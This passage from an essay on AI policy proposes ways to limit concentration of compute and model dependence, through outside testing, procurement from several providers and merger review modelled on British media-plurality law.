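Each measure could then trigger action under its own rules. A long internal lead in a dangerous field would lead to testing by outsiders. If one company controlled a large share of compute, there would be checks on who can direct that compute and for what purpose. Financial and health regulators would limit how many critical decisions depend on one model, and public bodies would have to show that they could replace a supplier within a set time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly advise governments to buy AI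 for critical systems from several independent providers.

The division can't be complete, because a merger that is harmless to customers may still bring two large stocks of chips under one owner. British law already handles such conflicts when newspapers or broadcasters merge. The competition authority assesses the effect on the market, and a minister can intervene separately to protect the range of voices in the media. A similar procedure for AI would let a safety regulator object to a merger without having to present its objection as a concern about prices.

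All of this assumes that parliaments write the other rules. Ribera argued in New York in September that traditional enforcement can come too late in digital markets and that rules need to be in place beforehand. Until those rules exist, competition authorities will often be the only officials who can demand a developer's contracts and internal documents, and they will face pressure to define markets narrowly enough to reach companies that people fear for other reasons.
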